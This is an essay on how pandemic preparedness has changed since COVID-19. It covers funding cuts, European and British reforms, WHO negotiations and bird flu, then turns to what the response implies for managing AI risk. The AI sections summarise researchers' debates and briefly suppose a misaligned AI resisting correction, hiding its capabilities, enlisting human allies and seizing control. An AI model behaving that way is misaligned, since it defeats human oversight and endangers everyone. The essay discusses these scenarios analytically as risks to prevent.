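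The union also counts roughly 50 Congress-funded programmes with hardly any staff, according to The Pulse of NH's *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026). Many of them cover areas such as smoking, epilepsy and injuries, so their lack of staff reveals little about pandemic preparedness. The health department replied that the CDC "continues to deliver on its critical public health responsibilities".

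Staff numbers are a crude measure of readiness. In January 2020 the CDC had its full workforce, yet it had a laboratory with two or three scientists make the national coronavirus test. The continuing loss of experienced leaders is more worrying. KJZZ's *Former CDC official on latest resignation* (2026) reports that the deputy director, Jennifer Shuford, resigned in October 2026 after four months. Heckman (2026) reports that the director, Erica Schwartz, acknowledged in November that employees' trust was at an "all-time low".

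Erin Abramsohn, a former CDC official, estimates in Truthout's *Experts Sound the Alarm* that state and local governments have also lost $11.4 billion in pandemic response funds since January 2025. She thinks the NIH has ended or suspended another $2.3 billion in research grants on COVID-19, vaccines and preparedness. Some of the $11.4 billion was left over from the emergency and would have run out anyway. The research grants are the greater loss for preparedness because they included a programme to find drugs against viruses that have not yet caused a pandemic.

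### Europe and Britain

The European Commission created the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority, or HERA, in September 2021. HERA is meant to do for Europe roughly what BARDA does for the United States. The Commission announced €6 billion in funding for HERA from 2022 to 2027 and advertised a total of almost €30 billion, most of it from other programmes that would have existed anyway.

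The LessWrong post uses a lower target of €4.5 billion and lists four sums for HERA so far: €1.28 billion, €1.27 billion, €0.73 billion and €0.358 billion. Its total of €3.28 billion leaves out the last sum. The correct total is €3.64 billion, which is 81% of the post's target and 61% of the Commission's. Both percentages are close to what one would expect after four of the six years. The trend is less encouraging, since the latest sum is 72% below the first.

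HERA spent some of its money on reserve vaccine manufacturing capacity, which economists had called for in 2021. In 2023 it signed contracts with manufacturers to reserve enough capacity to make 325 million doses a year in an emergency.

Britain began by investigating how well it had prepared before 2020. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 1 report, published in July 2024, found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had concentrated on influenza, assumed that it would spread whatever they did, and paid too little attention to stopping it. Responsibility was divided among too many committees and agencies, and ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific advice.

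The Inquiry's ten recommendations included simpler lines of responsibility, a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, outside "red teams" to challenge official plans, and an independent statutory body to check the whole system. In January 2025 the government accepted most of them, at least in part, but did not commit to the new body. In the autumn of 2025 it held Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history. Exercises only help if officials act on the results, and when COVID-19 arrived Britain had still not carried out many of the recommendations from its 2016 flu pandemic exercise.

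### New international rules

The International Health Regulations are the binding rules on how countries report and respond to outbreaks. In June 2024 WHO members added a level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", above the existing international emergency, and required each country to name an authority responsible for applying the rules. The changes took effect for most countries in September 2025. The United States rejected them, and its withdrawal from the WHO took effect on 22 January 2026 (*WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*, 2026, from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the WHO's pandemic agreement). The WHO, whose largest funder had been the United States, cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth.

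In May 2025 the WHO's remaining members adopted the Pandemic Agreement. Its central bargain is that countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens in return for a share of the products that companies develop from them. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests available to the WHO as they produced them. They would donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices.

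Manufacturers made roughly 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021, so a 20% share would have been about 2.2 billion, compared with the around 0.9 billion that COVAX delivered that year. The timing would have mattered even more than the total, because the share applies to doses as they are produced, so poor countries could not have been served last. But governments could still have blocked exports, as India did.

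The agreement is not in force. Members left the details of the exchange to an annex due by May 2026. They missed that deadline, and countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is complete, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that negotiators plan three more rounds early in 2027 and hope to finish by May. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

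Countries mainly disagree about who may use the sequences and on what terms. Rich countries want to allow anonymous downloads. Developing countries object that nobody could then tell which company owed them vaccines, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. The African countries have proposed that states or regions keep control of their pathogens and data. A manufacturer would need one contract with the state or region for access and another with the WHO for sharing the benefits, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*.

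The pandemic offers evidence both for open access to pathogen data and for contracts governing its use. In January 2020, open access let Moderna and the NIH settle on a vaccine design two days after the genome appeared online, and a system of contracts could have slowed them down. But poor countries shared their data freely and waited a year or more for vaccines. When South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant, other governments responded by banning flights from the region. A workable compromise might be for companies to register and accept the contract terms in advance, so that nobody has to negotiate during an outbreak.

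Caution explains part of the delay. Writing for a group that campaigns for developing countries, Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that some delegations saw no reason to rush when the stakes were so high. Their caution is reasonable, since a bad annex could last for decades, but the agreement protects nobody while negotiations continue.

### The Pandemic Fund and the 100-day goal

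The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank set up in 2022, gives grants to poorer countries for laboratories, disease surveillance and health workers. According to the LessWrong count, donors pledged $3 billion and the fund has received $3.1 billion, but it still needs to raise another $1 billion. Donors kept their pledge, but it was small. The WHO and the World Bank had estimated that poorer countries needed about $10.5 billion more in international funding every year, and the White House had asked for $4.5 billion for the fund in its 2022 request alone.

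The most ambitious goal, which the G7 countries endorsed in 2021, was to have vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. The American version added a target of having enough vaccine for the whole US population within 130 days.

Britain announced that it had authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine 326 days after the COVID-19 virus's genome was published. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on day 65, which would leave 35 days for all human testing under the new 100-day goal. Pfizer's phase 3 trial alone took 105 days to produce its first result. Speeding up laboratory work and manufacturing therefore cannot be enough to meet the goal.

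Scientists would have to do much of the testing before the pandemic. They could develop prototype vaccines for each family of dangerous viruses, show that these are safe and learn which immune responses give protection. When a new virus from one of these families appeared, they would only have to change the vaccine's target. Regulators could then allow limited use on the basis of antibody levels while a larger trial continued. The 2022 request included money for such prototypes. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) is funding some of this work, but nobody has yet produced a vaccine against a new disease in anywhere near 100 days.

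### Is spending a good measure of learning?

Several readers of the LessWrong post disputed its conclusion. One pointed out that donors had met one of the three large pledges in the tally, the EU had met about three-quarters of another with two years to go, and Congress had never granted the third. On this reading, most people had never cared much about preparing for the next pandemic, so governments did not create big programmes and then abandon them. Another blamed voters, who reward politicians for help they can see but not for preventing disasters. Both explanations fit the American vote of 2022 better than forgetfulness does, though the cancellations of 2025 were a reversal.

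Someone else asked how much would be the right amount. The post puts American losses from COVID-19 at about $5 trillion in health and $2 trillion in output in 2020. The reader took the first figure and a 1% chance of a similar pandemic each year, and suggested spending up to $10 billion annually. The expected loss on those assumptions is actually $50 billion a year, so $10 billion would be worth spending if it prevented a fifth of the damage. In general, preparedness pays for itself if

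share of the damage prevented > annual cost ÷ (yearly chance of a pandemic × loss)

The $88.2 billion request works out at $17.6 billion a year over five years. With a loss of $7 trillion and a 1% annual chance of a pandemic, the plan would have had to prevent about 25% of the damage to break even. At a 2% annual chance, which is about right if 1918 and 2020 are typical of a century, it would have had to prevent 13%. Nobody can be confident that the plan would have done so, but it probably would have if it had brought vaccines forward by even a few months. If Congress doubted the plan, it could have funded only the best parts.

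A more basic objection is that spending money is not the same as learning. One reader noted that many useful reforms, such as removing the obstacles to human challenge trials, cost almost nothing, and that governments can spend any amount without achieving much. CEI made a similar complaint from the right, that Congress had rewarded the CDC for its failures by increasing its budget without reforming it. Another reader suspected that preparedness money had helped cause the pandemic by funding gain-of-function research.

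The tally leaves out cheap improvements. In September 2024, for example, the CDC signed contracts with five commercial laboratory companies to develop and run tests early in an outbreak. South Korea had done something similar in January 2020, and the United States had lost weeks because it had no such arrangement.

The tally also leaves out official inquiries. The post's claim of "a complete lack of fault analysis" is wrong. A reader listed investigations in Britain, Sweden, Norway, Australia, New Zealand and several other countries. The United States never set up a national commission like the one that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, although congressional committees and federal auditors examined parts of the response. Inquiries show that a society can recognise its mistakes, but changing course is harder, and few of these countries have yet been tested on whether they did.

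### What has lasted

The most durable gains are technical. Before 2020 nobody had licensed an mRNA vaccine, and now companies can make them by the billion. Moderna has built factories in Britain, Canada and Australia under long-term agreements with their governments, so the American cancellations reduced the world's capacity less than they would have in 2020. A WHO-backed centre in South Africa is teaching manufacturers in poorer countries to make mRNA vaccines, though most have no product to sell yet.

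Sewage monitoring has also spread. Infected people shed the virus whether or not they see a doctor, so a few samples from a treatment plant can reveal an outbreak among many thousands of people. The CDC started a national system in September 2020 that grew to more than a thousand sites. In the EU, a law that took effect in January 2025 makes this monitoring part of the response to public health emergencies. The American system depends on annual budgets, so it is easier to cut than the EU's.

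The share of countries able to sequence genomes rose quickly during the emergency, from 54% in March 2021 to 68% in January 2022, according to the WHO. The machines and trained staff can also be used for other diseases if someone keeps paying for chemicals and repairs.

Britain's RECOVERY trial has also continued. Its researchers now test treatments for flu and pneumonia with the same simple method, so hospitals will not have to set up a trial from scratch when a new disease appears. This is probably the cheapest reform. It survived because it is useful in ordinary years, as are the mRNA factories and sequencing machines, whereas stockpiles and empty isolation wards have no regular users to defend them.

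### Bird flu and mpox as tests

The United States had a chance to use what it had learned when scientists found the H5N1 bird flu virus in its dairy cows in March 2024. About 70 people had caught the virus by early 2025, most of them farm workers, but it did not spread from person to person.

Testing people went better than in 2020 because public health laboratories already had a flu test that could detect the virus. But the agriculture department was slow to test cows widely. From April 2024 it required tests mainly for milking cows about to cross state lines, and it did not announce a national programme to test milk until December. Officials had made a similar mistake in early 2020, when they limited COVID-19 tests mainly to people who had recently travelled.

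The government's vaccine policy was better at first. It paid Moderna to develop an mRNA vaccine against bird flu before anyone knew whether the country would need one, but cancelled the contract in May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025) lists another mRNA vaccine against H5N1 among the projects that ended in August. CEPI later offered Moderna up to $54 million for a final trial, about a tenth of what the government had withdrawn.

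The cancellation looks like a mistake even if H5N1 never causes a pandemic. If a month's delay in a pandemic vaccine costs the country $50 billion, as in the earlier calculation for Operation Warp Speed, a $600 million project that saves one month is worth funding when the chance of needing it is above 1.2%. Existing stockpiles of conventional bird flu vaccine lower the value of a new one, but an mRNA vaccine is easier to update if the virus changes.

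Mpox tested whether rich countries would share vaccines. When the disease reached rich countries in 2022, they bought most of the available vaccine and soon began vaccinating people at risk. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had far more deaths, received its first doses on 5 September 2024, three weeks after the WHO declared an international emergency over a new strain there. Slow approval by the WHO and Congolese regulators caused some of the delay, and a lack of money and donated doses caused much of the rest. The Pandemic Agreement's 20% share would not have helped, because it applies only in a pandemic emergency, which the mpox outbreak never became.

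## What the response implies about competence in handling AI risk

Since 2020, several AI researchers have used the pandemic response to predict how governments would handle advanced AI. Their main worry is a failure of alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A powerful system with the wrong aims might resist correction and, in the worst case, permanently take control from people. The pessimists among these researchers argue that institutions that failed against COVID-19 will also fail against misaligned AI.

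### An existential risk "on easy mode"

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, called the coronavirus an existential risk "on easy mode". Respected people had warned of a pandemic in detail for decades. Everyone understands disease, there were well-known precedents, and preparation would have been cheap. The virus spread slowly enough for people to see it coming. Some places stopped it with travel bans, contact tracing and home-made masks, but most of the world failed to. Branwen concluded that any danger arriving in less than several decades comes too fast for human institutions to handle.

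Unlike a virus, a capable AI system could also plan. It might hide what it can do or find people willing to defend it. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, expects AI to become a partisan issue, which would give dangerous systems human allies against regulation.

Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, made a more detailed comparison in a 2020 post, *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*. In a slow takeoff, AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it over years, rather than the days to months of a fast takeoff. Krakovna used alignment researcher Paul Christiano's economic definition, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a four-year doubling would mean growth of about 19% a year (2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19), compared with roughly 3% now.

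A slow AI takeoff should be safer because people have time to learn and react. Krakovna argued that governments had the same advantages in the pandemic and that most wasted them.

| Advantage of going slowly | In the pandemic | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from experience | Lessons from SARS did not carry over to a virus that people spread without symptoms | Fixes for weaker systems may not work on more general ones |
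| Warning signs | Western countries had at least a month's notice, and most did not stock up on equipment or expand testing | Governments may be slower still when the danger is less tangible |
| Agreement that there is a problem | People were still comparing the virus to flu in March 2020 | People may dismiss each advance as "not real AI" until it is too late |

The first row describes Europe and America better than East Asia. South Korea started testing quickly because of its experience with MERS, so at least one government learned from an earlier outbreak that had hurt it.

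In a later review of her post, Krakovna added that Britain had delayed restrictions against the Alpha variant to avoid cancelling Christmas, and that several countries banned travel to keep out Omicron when it was already spreading at home. But she thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus. That gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least against dangers similar to those they have already faced.

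One reader objected to Krakovna's comparison because the virus appeared suddenly, as AI would in a fast takeoff, whereas the effects of gradually improving AI would be as obvious to everyone as cars are. Krakovna partly agreed. She compared the response after January 2020 to a takeoff lasting months, and the poor preparation before 2020 to a slow takeoff. But she doubted that visible effects would make people agree about the danger, since someone with a household robot might dismiss the danger because the robot had never tried to take over the world.

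### Does failure at one task predict failure at the next?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, is more pessimistic. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) He thinks we will avoid ruin only if a leading developer has enough time, its staff recognise danger signs, researchers do much of the alignment work before they have AGI to study, and governments don't wreck the effort.

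Long lists of this kind can make almost any outcome look unlikely, because people multiply the probabilities as if the steps were independent. Soares accepts that the steps are related and thinks general competence connects them. He judges the world's general competence by the American government, which stopped private laboratories from testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought, and told citizens not to wear masks.

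A small model shows what the connection does. Suppose three things must go right. In a competent world each goes right 90% of the time, and in an incompetent world 10% of the time. If the two worlds are equally likely, each step on its own has a 50% chance. Multiplying three of those gives 12.5%, but the correct figure is

½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ ≈ 36.5%

If someone concludes from the pandemic that the chance of living in the competent world is only a third, the figure drops to about 24%. As Soares points out, correlation between the steps makes the outlook better than simple multiplication would indicate. But it also means that one piece of bad news about competence lowers the odds at every step.

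The weak part of Soares's argument is the assumption that competence carries over from one task to another. Britain locked down too late but then ran RECOVERY, the most useful drug trial of the pandemic. The American government held up testing in February 2020 but was paying for six vaccines by the autumn. China suppressed the virus for nearly three years, then reopened with many of its oldest citizens poorly protected. The index that tried to measure countries' general readiness ranked the United States first. How well a government did depended heavily on the task and on who was in charge of it, so failure at one task is weaker evidence about the next than Soares assumes.

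Soares says his conclusion would be wrong if humanity rapidly became much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else. The vaccine programme was roughly that kind of exception, though scientists already knew how to approach the problem.

### How far to update

Christiano writes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, that in 2019 he was 50-50 on whether humanity would rise to the challenge of a new problem with very high stakes. COVID-19 lowered his confidence, though he does not say by how much.

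Probability theory gives a rule for such changes:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if institutions are incompetent ÷ chance of it if they are competent)

The failures of 2020 are evidence that institutions are incompetent only to the extent that incompetent institutions were more likely to produce them than competent ones. Someone who starts at even odds and thinks incompetent institutions were twice as likely to produce them ends at 2 to 1, or a 67% chance that institutions are incompetent.

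| How many times likelier the failures are under incompetence | New probability, starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 55% | 83% |
| 2 | 67% | 89% |
| 5 | 83% | 95% |
| 10 | 91% | 98% |

The right ratio depends on the failure. Good laboratories sometimes ship a faulty test kit, so the ratio for the CDC's contaminated batch should be not far above 1. It is much harder to imagine a competent agency going eleven days without finding out how many laboratories could test, so the ratio for that failure should be higher.

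The full ratio applies to each failure only if the failures are independent evidence, and many of the American ones were not. The same agency, with the same habits, held up laboratory tests, was slow to allow home tests and refused to stretch vaccine doses. Five independent failures with a ratio of 2 each would give odds of 32 to 1, or 97%. If the first failure has a ratio of 2 and each of the next four has a ratio of only 1.1, the odds are about 2.9 to 1, or 75%.

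The same calculation has to include the vaccines. If competent institutions were twice as likely as incompetent ones to produce a vaccine within a year, the vaccine cancels a ratio of 2 and returns the odds to even. A pessimist can answer that incompetent institutions might well have managed it too, because it built on decades of research and a small group could do most of the remaining work. If competent institutions had an 80% chance of succeeding and incompetent ones 60%, the odds of incompetence would fall only from 2:1 to 1.5:1, a probability of 60%. Another writer on the forum thought that humanity had solved the technical problem of COVID-19 brilliantly but still failed for political reasons, and wondered whether the same could happen with alignment.

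A large change in how competent we think institutions are produces a smaller change in how likely we think they are to mishandle AI. Suppose incompetent institutions have a 90% chance of mishandling AI and competent ones have a 50% chance. Raising the probability that institutions are incompetent from 50% to 67% then raises the overall chance of mishandling AI from 70% to 77%. These inputs are invented, but any plausible set would also produce a smaller change for AI than for institutions.

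Most people who drew the comparison say it changed their own views only slightly. Krakovna called the pandemic a minor update because the response only mildly surprised her. Dai was already pessimistic and said the pandemic mainly gave him a clearer picture of how coordination fails. Christiano remains more hopeful than Yudkowsky about politics. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly governments would react if they thought an AI company might secretly take over the world.

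### Years instead of weeks

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised Krakovna's post for his newsletter, agreed that governments had handled the pandemic worse than they could have. He doubted that the failure carried over to AI.

One of Shah's reasons was that governments would have years to act in a slow takeoff. Most institutions took about two months to act on COVID-19, from mid-January to mid-March 2020, which was too slow for a virus whose cases doubled every few days. Shah conceded that AI may never produce the kind of obvious crisis that made governments hurry in March.

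The record on preparedness suggests that this drawback matters more than the extra time. Britain had more than three years to act on its 2016 flu exercise and left many of the recommendations undone. Congress turned down the $88.2 billion request while people were still dying. Governments did better once the danger was close and visible. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* predicts that people will face such a moment again, perhaps with a one-in-five chance of a dangerously fast AI takeoff a few months away. Whether a late rush would help depends on how much can still be done by then.

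Shah also argued that the aim with AI is prevention. Developers can try to find and fix misalignment before anyone uses a powerful system, whereas doctors had to limit the damage from a virus that was already spreading. He thought the fair comparison was with efforts to stop pandemics from starting, and he was not sure these had been inadequate given what people knew before 2020. Krakovna replied that governments could have reduced contact with wild animals that carry viruses and made laboratories safer. Shah agreed that this would lower the risk but said no policy could remove it. Neither could point to much evidence, because nobody can count the pandemics that didn't happen.

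His third argument was that COVID-19 brought problems that recent epidemics had not, such as a shortage of masks in every country at once, which left no unaffected country to supply the rest. By contrast, he thought the causes of misalignment would stay much the same as systems grew more capable, and researchers could study them in weak systems first. Another reader answered that many of the worst failures had been on well-understood problems. Shah accepted this and edited his comment to say that novelty did not explain the failures away.

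Shah kept his claim about AI, which readers also disputed. One reader gave the example of a system that has learned to value humans and then learns that humans are made of atoms. The system would have to work out what its values now applied to, and nothing in today's systems would have prepared researchers for the result. Shah expected this would either cause no trouble or show up in systems less general than people.

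In the same discussion, Shah put the chance of extinction in a slow takeoff below 80% and probably below 50%. He thought people could agree not to build the most powerful systems if alignment proved impossible. He also noted that a crude extrapolation from the pandemic is fairly reassuring, because humanity cut COVID-19 deaths to a fraction of what they might have been. That would predict a bad but survivable outcome with AI. He did not believe in this kind of extrapolation, but mentioned it for people who extrapolate from the failures of the response.

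*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a post written later in the pandemic, argues that crises usually end somewhere between the best and worst outcomes, so people should give less weight to both utopia and extinction, and that imperfect fixes for alignment may be good enough. A commenter asked what happens if the middle outcome is that everyone dies. In a pandemic, a government that does half of what it should still saves many people. A partial solution to alignment might work nearly as well as a complete one or not at all, and the pandemic offers no evidence about which.

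### What the better responses prove

Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher who saw some governments' decisions from the inside, thinks the pessimists focus too much on the United States. Early responses ranged from very poor to quite competent, and besides Taiwan he lists Australia, Czechia, Vietnam, New Zealand and Iceland among the countries that acted sensibly at first. He considers good responses unusual but well within human reach, and put the gap between a typical early response and a good one at one to two standard deviations. If response quality follows a bell curve, about 2% to 16% of governments would do at least that well, or 4 to 31 of the world's roughly 195 countries.

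Dai asked what had made the difference. If it was experience of SARS, for example, then AI offers no equivalent. Kulveit thought several things had mattered:

- an adviser with a good understanding of the problem, in the room when politicians panicked
- experience of SARS
- how far people trusted institutions rather than their neighbours' opinions
- technological capacity
- the government's ability to carry out many tasks quickly

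He expected the first and fourth to go better with AI than they had with the virus. He also observed that most governments copy others in a new crisis, so one good early example could spread.

Kulveit's list of countries somewhat supports Dai's doubt, since every country on it except Czechia was an island or had dealt with SARS, and Czechia's success did not last. An island could protect itself by controlling arrivals, though Britain failed to do so, but a country cannot use geography to isolate itself from an AI system that somebody else has built.

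New Zealand could close its border, so its caution protected New Zealanders whatever Americans did. A border would not contain a badly aligned AI system, and if a single one could endanger everyone, everyone's safety would depend on the least careful developer. Suppose ten independent developers, each in a different country, each have a 90% chance of being careful enough. If a careless developer harmed only its own country, nine of the ten countries would be safe on average, but if it could harm everybody, the chance that everybody would be safe is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A few capable governments would then have to restrain the rest, perhaps by controlling the supply of advanced chips, which few companies can make.

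Dai also argued that AI is a harder problem than the pandemic. People can picture how a disease spreads and what stops it, and they had encountered similar diseases before. Good masks and closed borders were much less burdensome than anything that would work against AI. A virus does not respond intelligently to efforts to stop it, and AI raises nearly every political dispute that the pandemic did, as well as new ones, such as whose values a system should have and whether AI systems deserve rights.

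Kulveit disagreed about how intuitive the pandemic had been, because many officials did not grasp exponential growth. His group built an educational game to explain it, and some policymakers said the game had helped them understand a year into the pandemic. He also pointed out that COVID-19 killed people but did not threaten states, some of which gained power from it. Governments might work harder against something that could destroy them. This is a serious gap in the argument from "easy mode", because failure on an easy problem predicts failure on a hard one only if people put in similar effort both times.

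The variation between countries can also support pessimism. Another commenter took COVID-19 and climate change as evidence that humanity suffers ten to a hundred times more damage from large risks than it needs to. The American excess death rate in 2020 and 2021 was about 45 times South Korea's, which gives that multiplier some support. The commenter then guessed that even the best possible handling of AI would lose 1% of the future's value, so the actual handling might lose 10 to 100%.

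### Would fear of new technology slow AI down?

In an online debate in late 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, who then worked on AI governance at OpenAI, drew opposite lessons from the pandemic. Yudkowsky asked what rule of thumb could have predicted that the FDA would stop hospitals from using their own coronavirus tests. The best he had found was to expect astonishing incompetence, with the government doing exactly the wrong thing in some way nobody could foresee. Ngo suggested that governments will accept enormous losses by restricting new technologies to avoid even a small risk of great harm. If so, they might restrict AI.

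Yudkowsky called this absurdly optimistic. He thought Ngo was describing a massive failure so abstractly that it sounded like a promise of success next time. He also said the description did not fit, because the hospitals' virus tests were well-established technology and the real danger was having too few of them. In his view, a government that feared small risks of great harm would also have banned gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more transmissible or more harmful in order to study them.

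Ngo answered that he was not predicting a good outcome. He wanted to show that Yudkowsky had picked the gloomiest reading of ambiguous evidence, and asked what could have led anyone to forecast that many countries would order severe lockdowns. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not foreseen them and had expected the virus to spread through everyone. In a later comment Ngo added that the United States had in fact restricted gain-of-function research, but the ban had not lasted. It had stopped funding some of these experiments in 2014 and resumed in 2017. (President Trump ordered a new suspension in May 2025.)

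The vaccine suspensions of March 2021 support Ngo's general point, since governments stopped using a valuable vaccine over a rare side effect. But officials could do that because nobody may sell or give a vaccine without their permission, whereas a company can release most software without asking anyone. The bias that made drug regulators too slow in the pandemic would slow AI only if a law gave some agency the power to block releases. One participant in the discussion of Krakovna's post expected such a body to appear in some form, perhaps as a department inside an AI company, and to behave much as the FDA had, which could be an improvement for AI.

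Yudkowsky thought there was a more than 50% chance that any particular government would prepare for AGI no better than governments had prepared for pandemics before 2020 or for mortgage defaults before 2007. He thought the best cooperation possible was what the United States and the Soviet Union had managed over nuclear weapons, including a direct line between their leaders, and he doubted that today's governments could repeat it.

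Nuclear weapons are a useful alternative to the pandemic as a test case. In another session with Yudkowsky, Ngo thought a 1930s Yudkowsky would have dismissed an accurate account of the next 80 years as insanely optimistic. Yudkowsky agreed that things had gone surprisingly well, but he attributed this to features that AI lacks. Few countries had uranium or could build centrifuges, and nobody stood to gain from a nuclear war. Nuclear bombs also do not make their owners steadily richer until they reach an unknown threshold and destroy the world.

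Yudkowsky cited biological weapons as a worse precedent, crediting the point to Carl Shulman, a researcher also in the session. Countries signed a treaty against them that had no means of verification, and the Soviet Union kept a large secret programme. Shulman imagined governments similarly signing a pleasant statement of AI safety principles and then building dangerous systems anyway. Yudkowsky found this very plausible.

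Anyone forecasting from history therefore has at least three cases to draw on, and they support different forecasts. The pandemic is the most recent and best documented, which is a reason to study it closely but not to give it more weight than the others.

### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

People who fear AI often want governments to act faster and with more authority. The pandemic is evidence of how governments use such authority.

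Singapore told users of its contact-tracing app that officials would use the data only to trace contacts. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could obtain it for criminal investigations. After a public outcry, the government passed a law limiting police use of the data to investigations of serious crimes. In the United States, a CDC order of March 2020 let border officials expel migrants without the usual hearings, on the grounds that they might spread the virus. The agency decided in April 2022 that the order was no longer necessary, but states that wanted to keep it went to court, and it stayed in force until May 2023. By then officials had expelled people more than two million times.

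An AI emergency could justify similar steps, such as monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power or keeping research secret. A government that controlled the most capable systems would also have far more to gain from keeping its powers than any health ministry did in 2020. If governments are as incompetent as pessimists like Soares think, giving them broad authority over AI is risky, but without that authority nobody can restrain a careless developer. Expiry dates, narrow purposes and court review reduce the danger, though the American border order shows that courts can also prolong a measure.

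### From the Vaccine Taskforce to the AI Security Institute

The British government regarded its COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce as a success that it could copy for AI. In April 2023 it announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it said was modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, with an initial £100 million. Ian Hogarth, who had invested in AI companies, took charge in June. Like Kate Bingham, who had led the Vaccine Taskforce, he came from outside government and reported to the prime minister.

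Hogarth reported that the whole department had one full-time researcher with experience of the most advanced AI. Within months he had recruited experts from leading companies and universities, which shows that a government can acquire technical skill quickly when it offers people a clear job and direct access to ministers. The body became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023 and the AI Safety Institute in November, when Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and focused it more on crime and national security.

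The institute tests advanced AI systems, some of them before release, and publishes research and testing software. That is an achievement for a body that began with less than a hundredth of what auditors thought Britain's vaccine programme might cost. But it lacks some of what made the Vaccine Taskforce work. Bingham's team could sign contracts, and everyone could judge its success by whether people got effective vaccines. There is no agreed test for whether an advanced AI system is safe enough. The institute also relies on companies for access, and it has no legal power to stop a release if it finds something alarming.

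## Whether an AI disaster short of catastrophe would prompt action

The AI Security Institute has no power to stop a dangerous release, and many people expect governments to take such powers only after something frightening happens. Mengesha (2026) reports in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that many researchers think strict and costly measures will become politically possible only after harmful incidents or near-misses. Such an incident is called a warning shot, meaning a harmful event short of catastrophe that reveals a danger while there is still time to act.

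History gives some support to the hope that a smaller AI disaster would prompt action. In *Pandemic ethics*, a March 2020 post, the philosopher Anders Sandberg points out that the Cuban missile crisis led to a hotline between Washington and Moscow and a partial ban on nuclear tests. But the 1918 flu soon faded from public memory, and China's live-animal markets stayed open after SARS. South Korea did better, changing its law on emergency tests after a MERS outbreak that killed 38 people.

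A mild disaster can also lead people to underestimate the next one. Sandberg cites research on hurricanes which found that people who had come through one unharmed tended to think the next would be less dangerous, while those who had been harmed were more likely to evacuate.

### Soares's test

Nate Soares argued in 2022 that warning shots, meaning AI disasters short of catastrophe, probably wouldn't change much. Early in 2021 he had urged effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, to get governments to take biological risks seriously. He called this a practice run for AI.

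Soares's example was a ban on gain-of-function research, which he thought should be far easier than restricting AI. Governments often fund the research, no large industry profits from it, and a pandemic had just killed millions. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to continue, and the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is more abstract. Soares reasoned that if the world could not agree to ban gain-of-function research, it would not agree to restrict AI. He wrote that despite a valiant effort, his allies had achieved approximately nothing, and that the American government was still paying for the experiments.

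Soares considered two replies. One was that AI might need only modest and imprecise help from governments, a view he said he didn't really understand. The other was that advisers who worried about these dangers were still young and would have more influence in 20 years. He had some sympathy for this, but asked why such advisers would be so much more persuasive in 2041 than they were in 2021.

A reader asked whether a restriction on gain-of-function research within the next year would change his mind. No restriction came within that year, but the United States has since adopted one.

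### Gain-of-function policy since 2014

In 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu in federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The accidents had caused no outbreak, so even a small warning was enough to prompt action, but the pause lasted only three years.

| Date | American measure | What became of it |
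|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Pause in funding for some experiments on three kinds of virus | Lifted in December 2017 in favour of case-by-case review |
| May 2024 | Broader policy on reviewing risky research | Due to take effect on 6 May 2025, the day after President Trump ordered its replacement |
| May 2025 | Executive order suspending federal funding | Still in force for flagged projects in autumn 2026 |
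| July 2026 | Policy prohibiting federal funding | Detailed guidance due in November 2026 |

The dates for the 2024 policy come from the U.S. Government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy* (2024). The May 2025 order ended funding for gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" such as China. NIH said it would suspend all other dangerous gain-of-function projects until a new policy was ready, according to a notice that the University of Maine passed on to its researchers. The order gave officials 120 days to write that policy, according to *Gain-of-Function Is Back*, an article by Renz, a critic of the government's approach. Officials took more than 14 months to write it.

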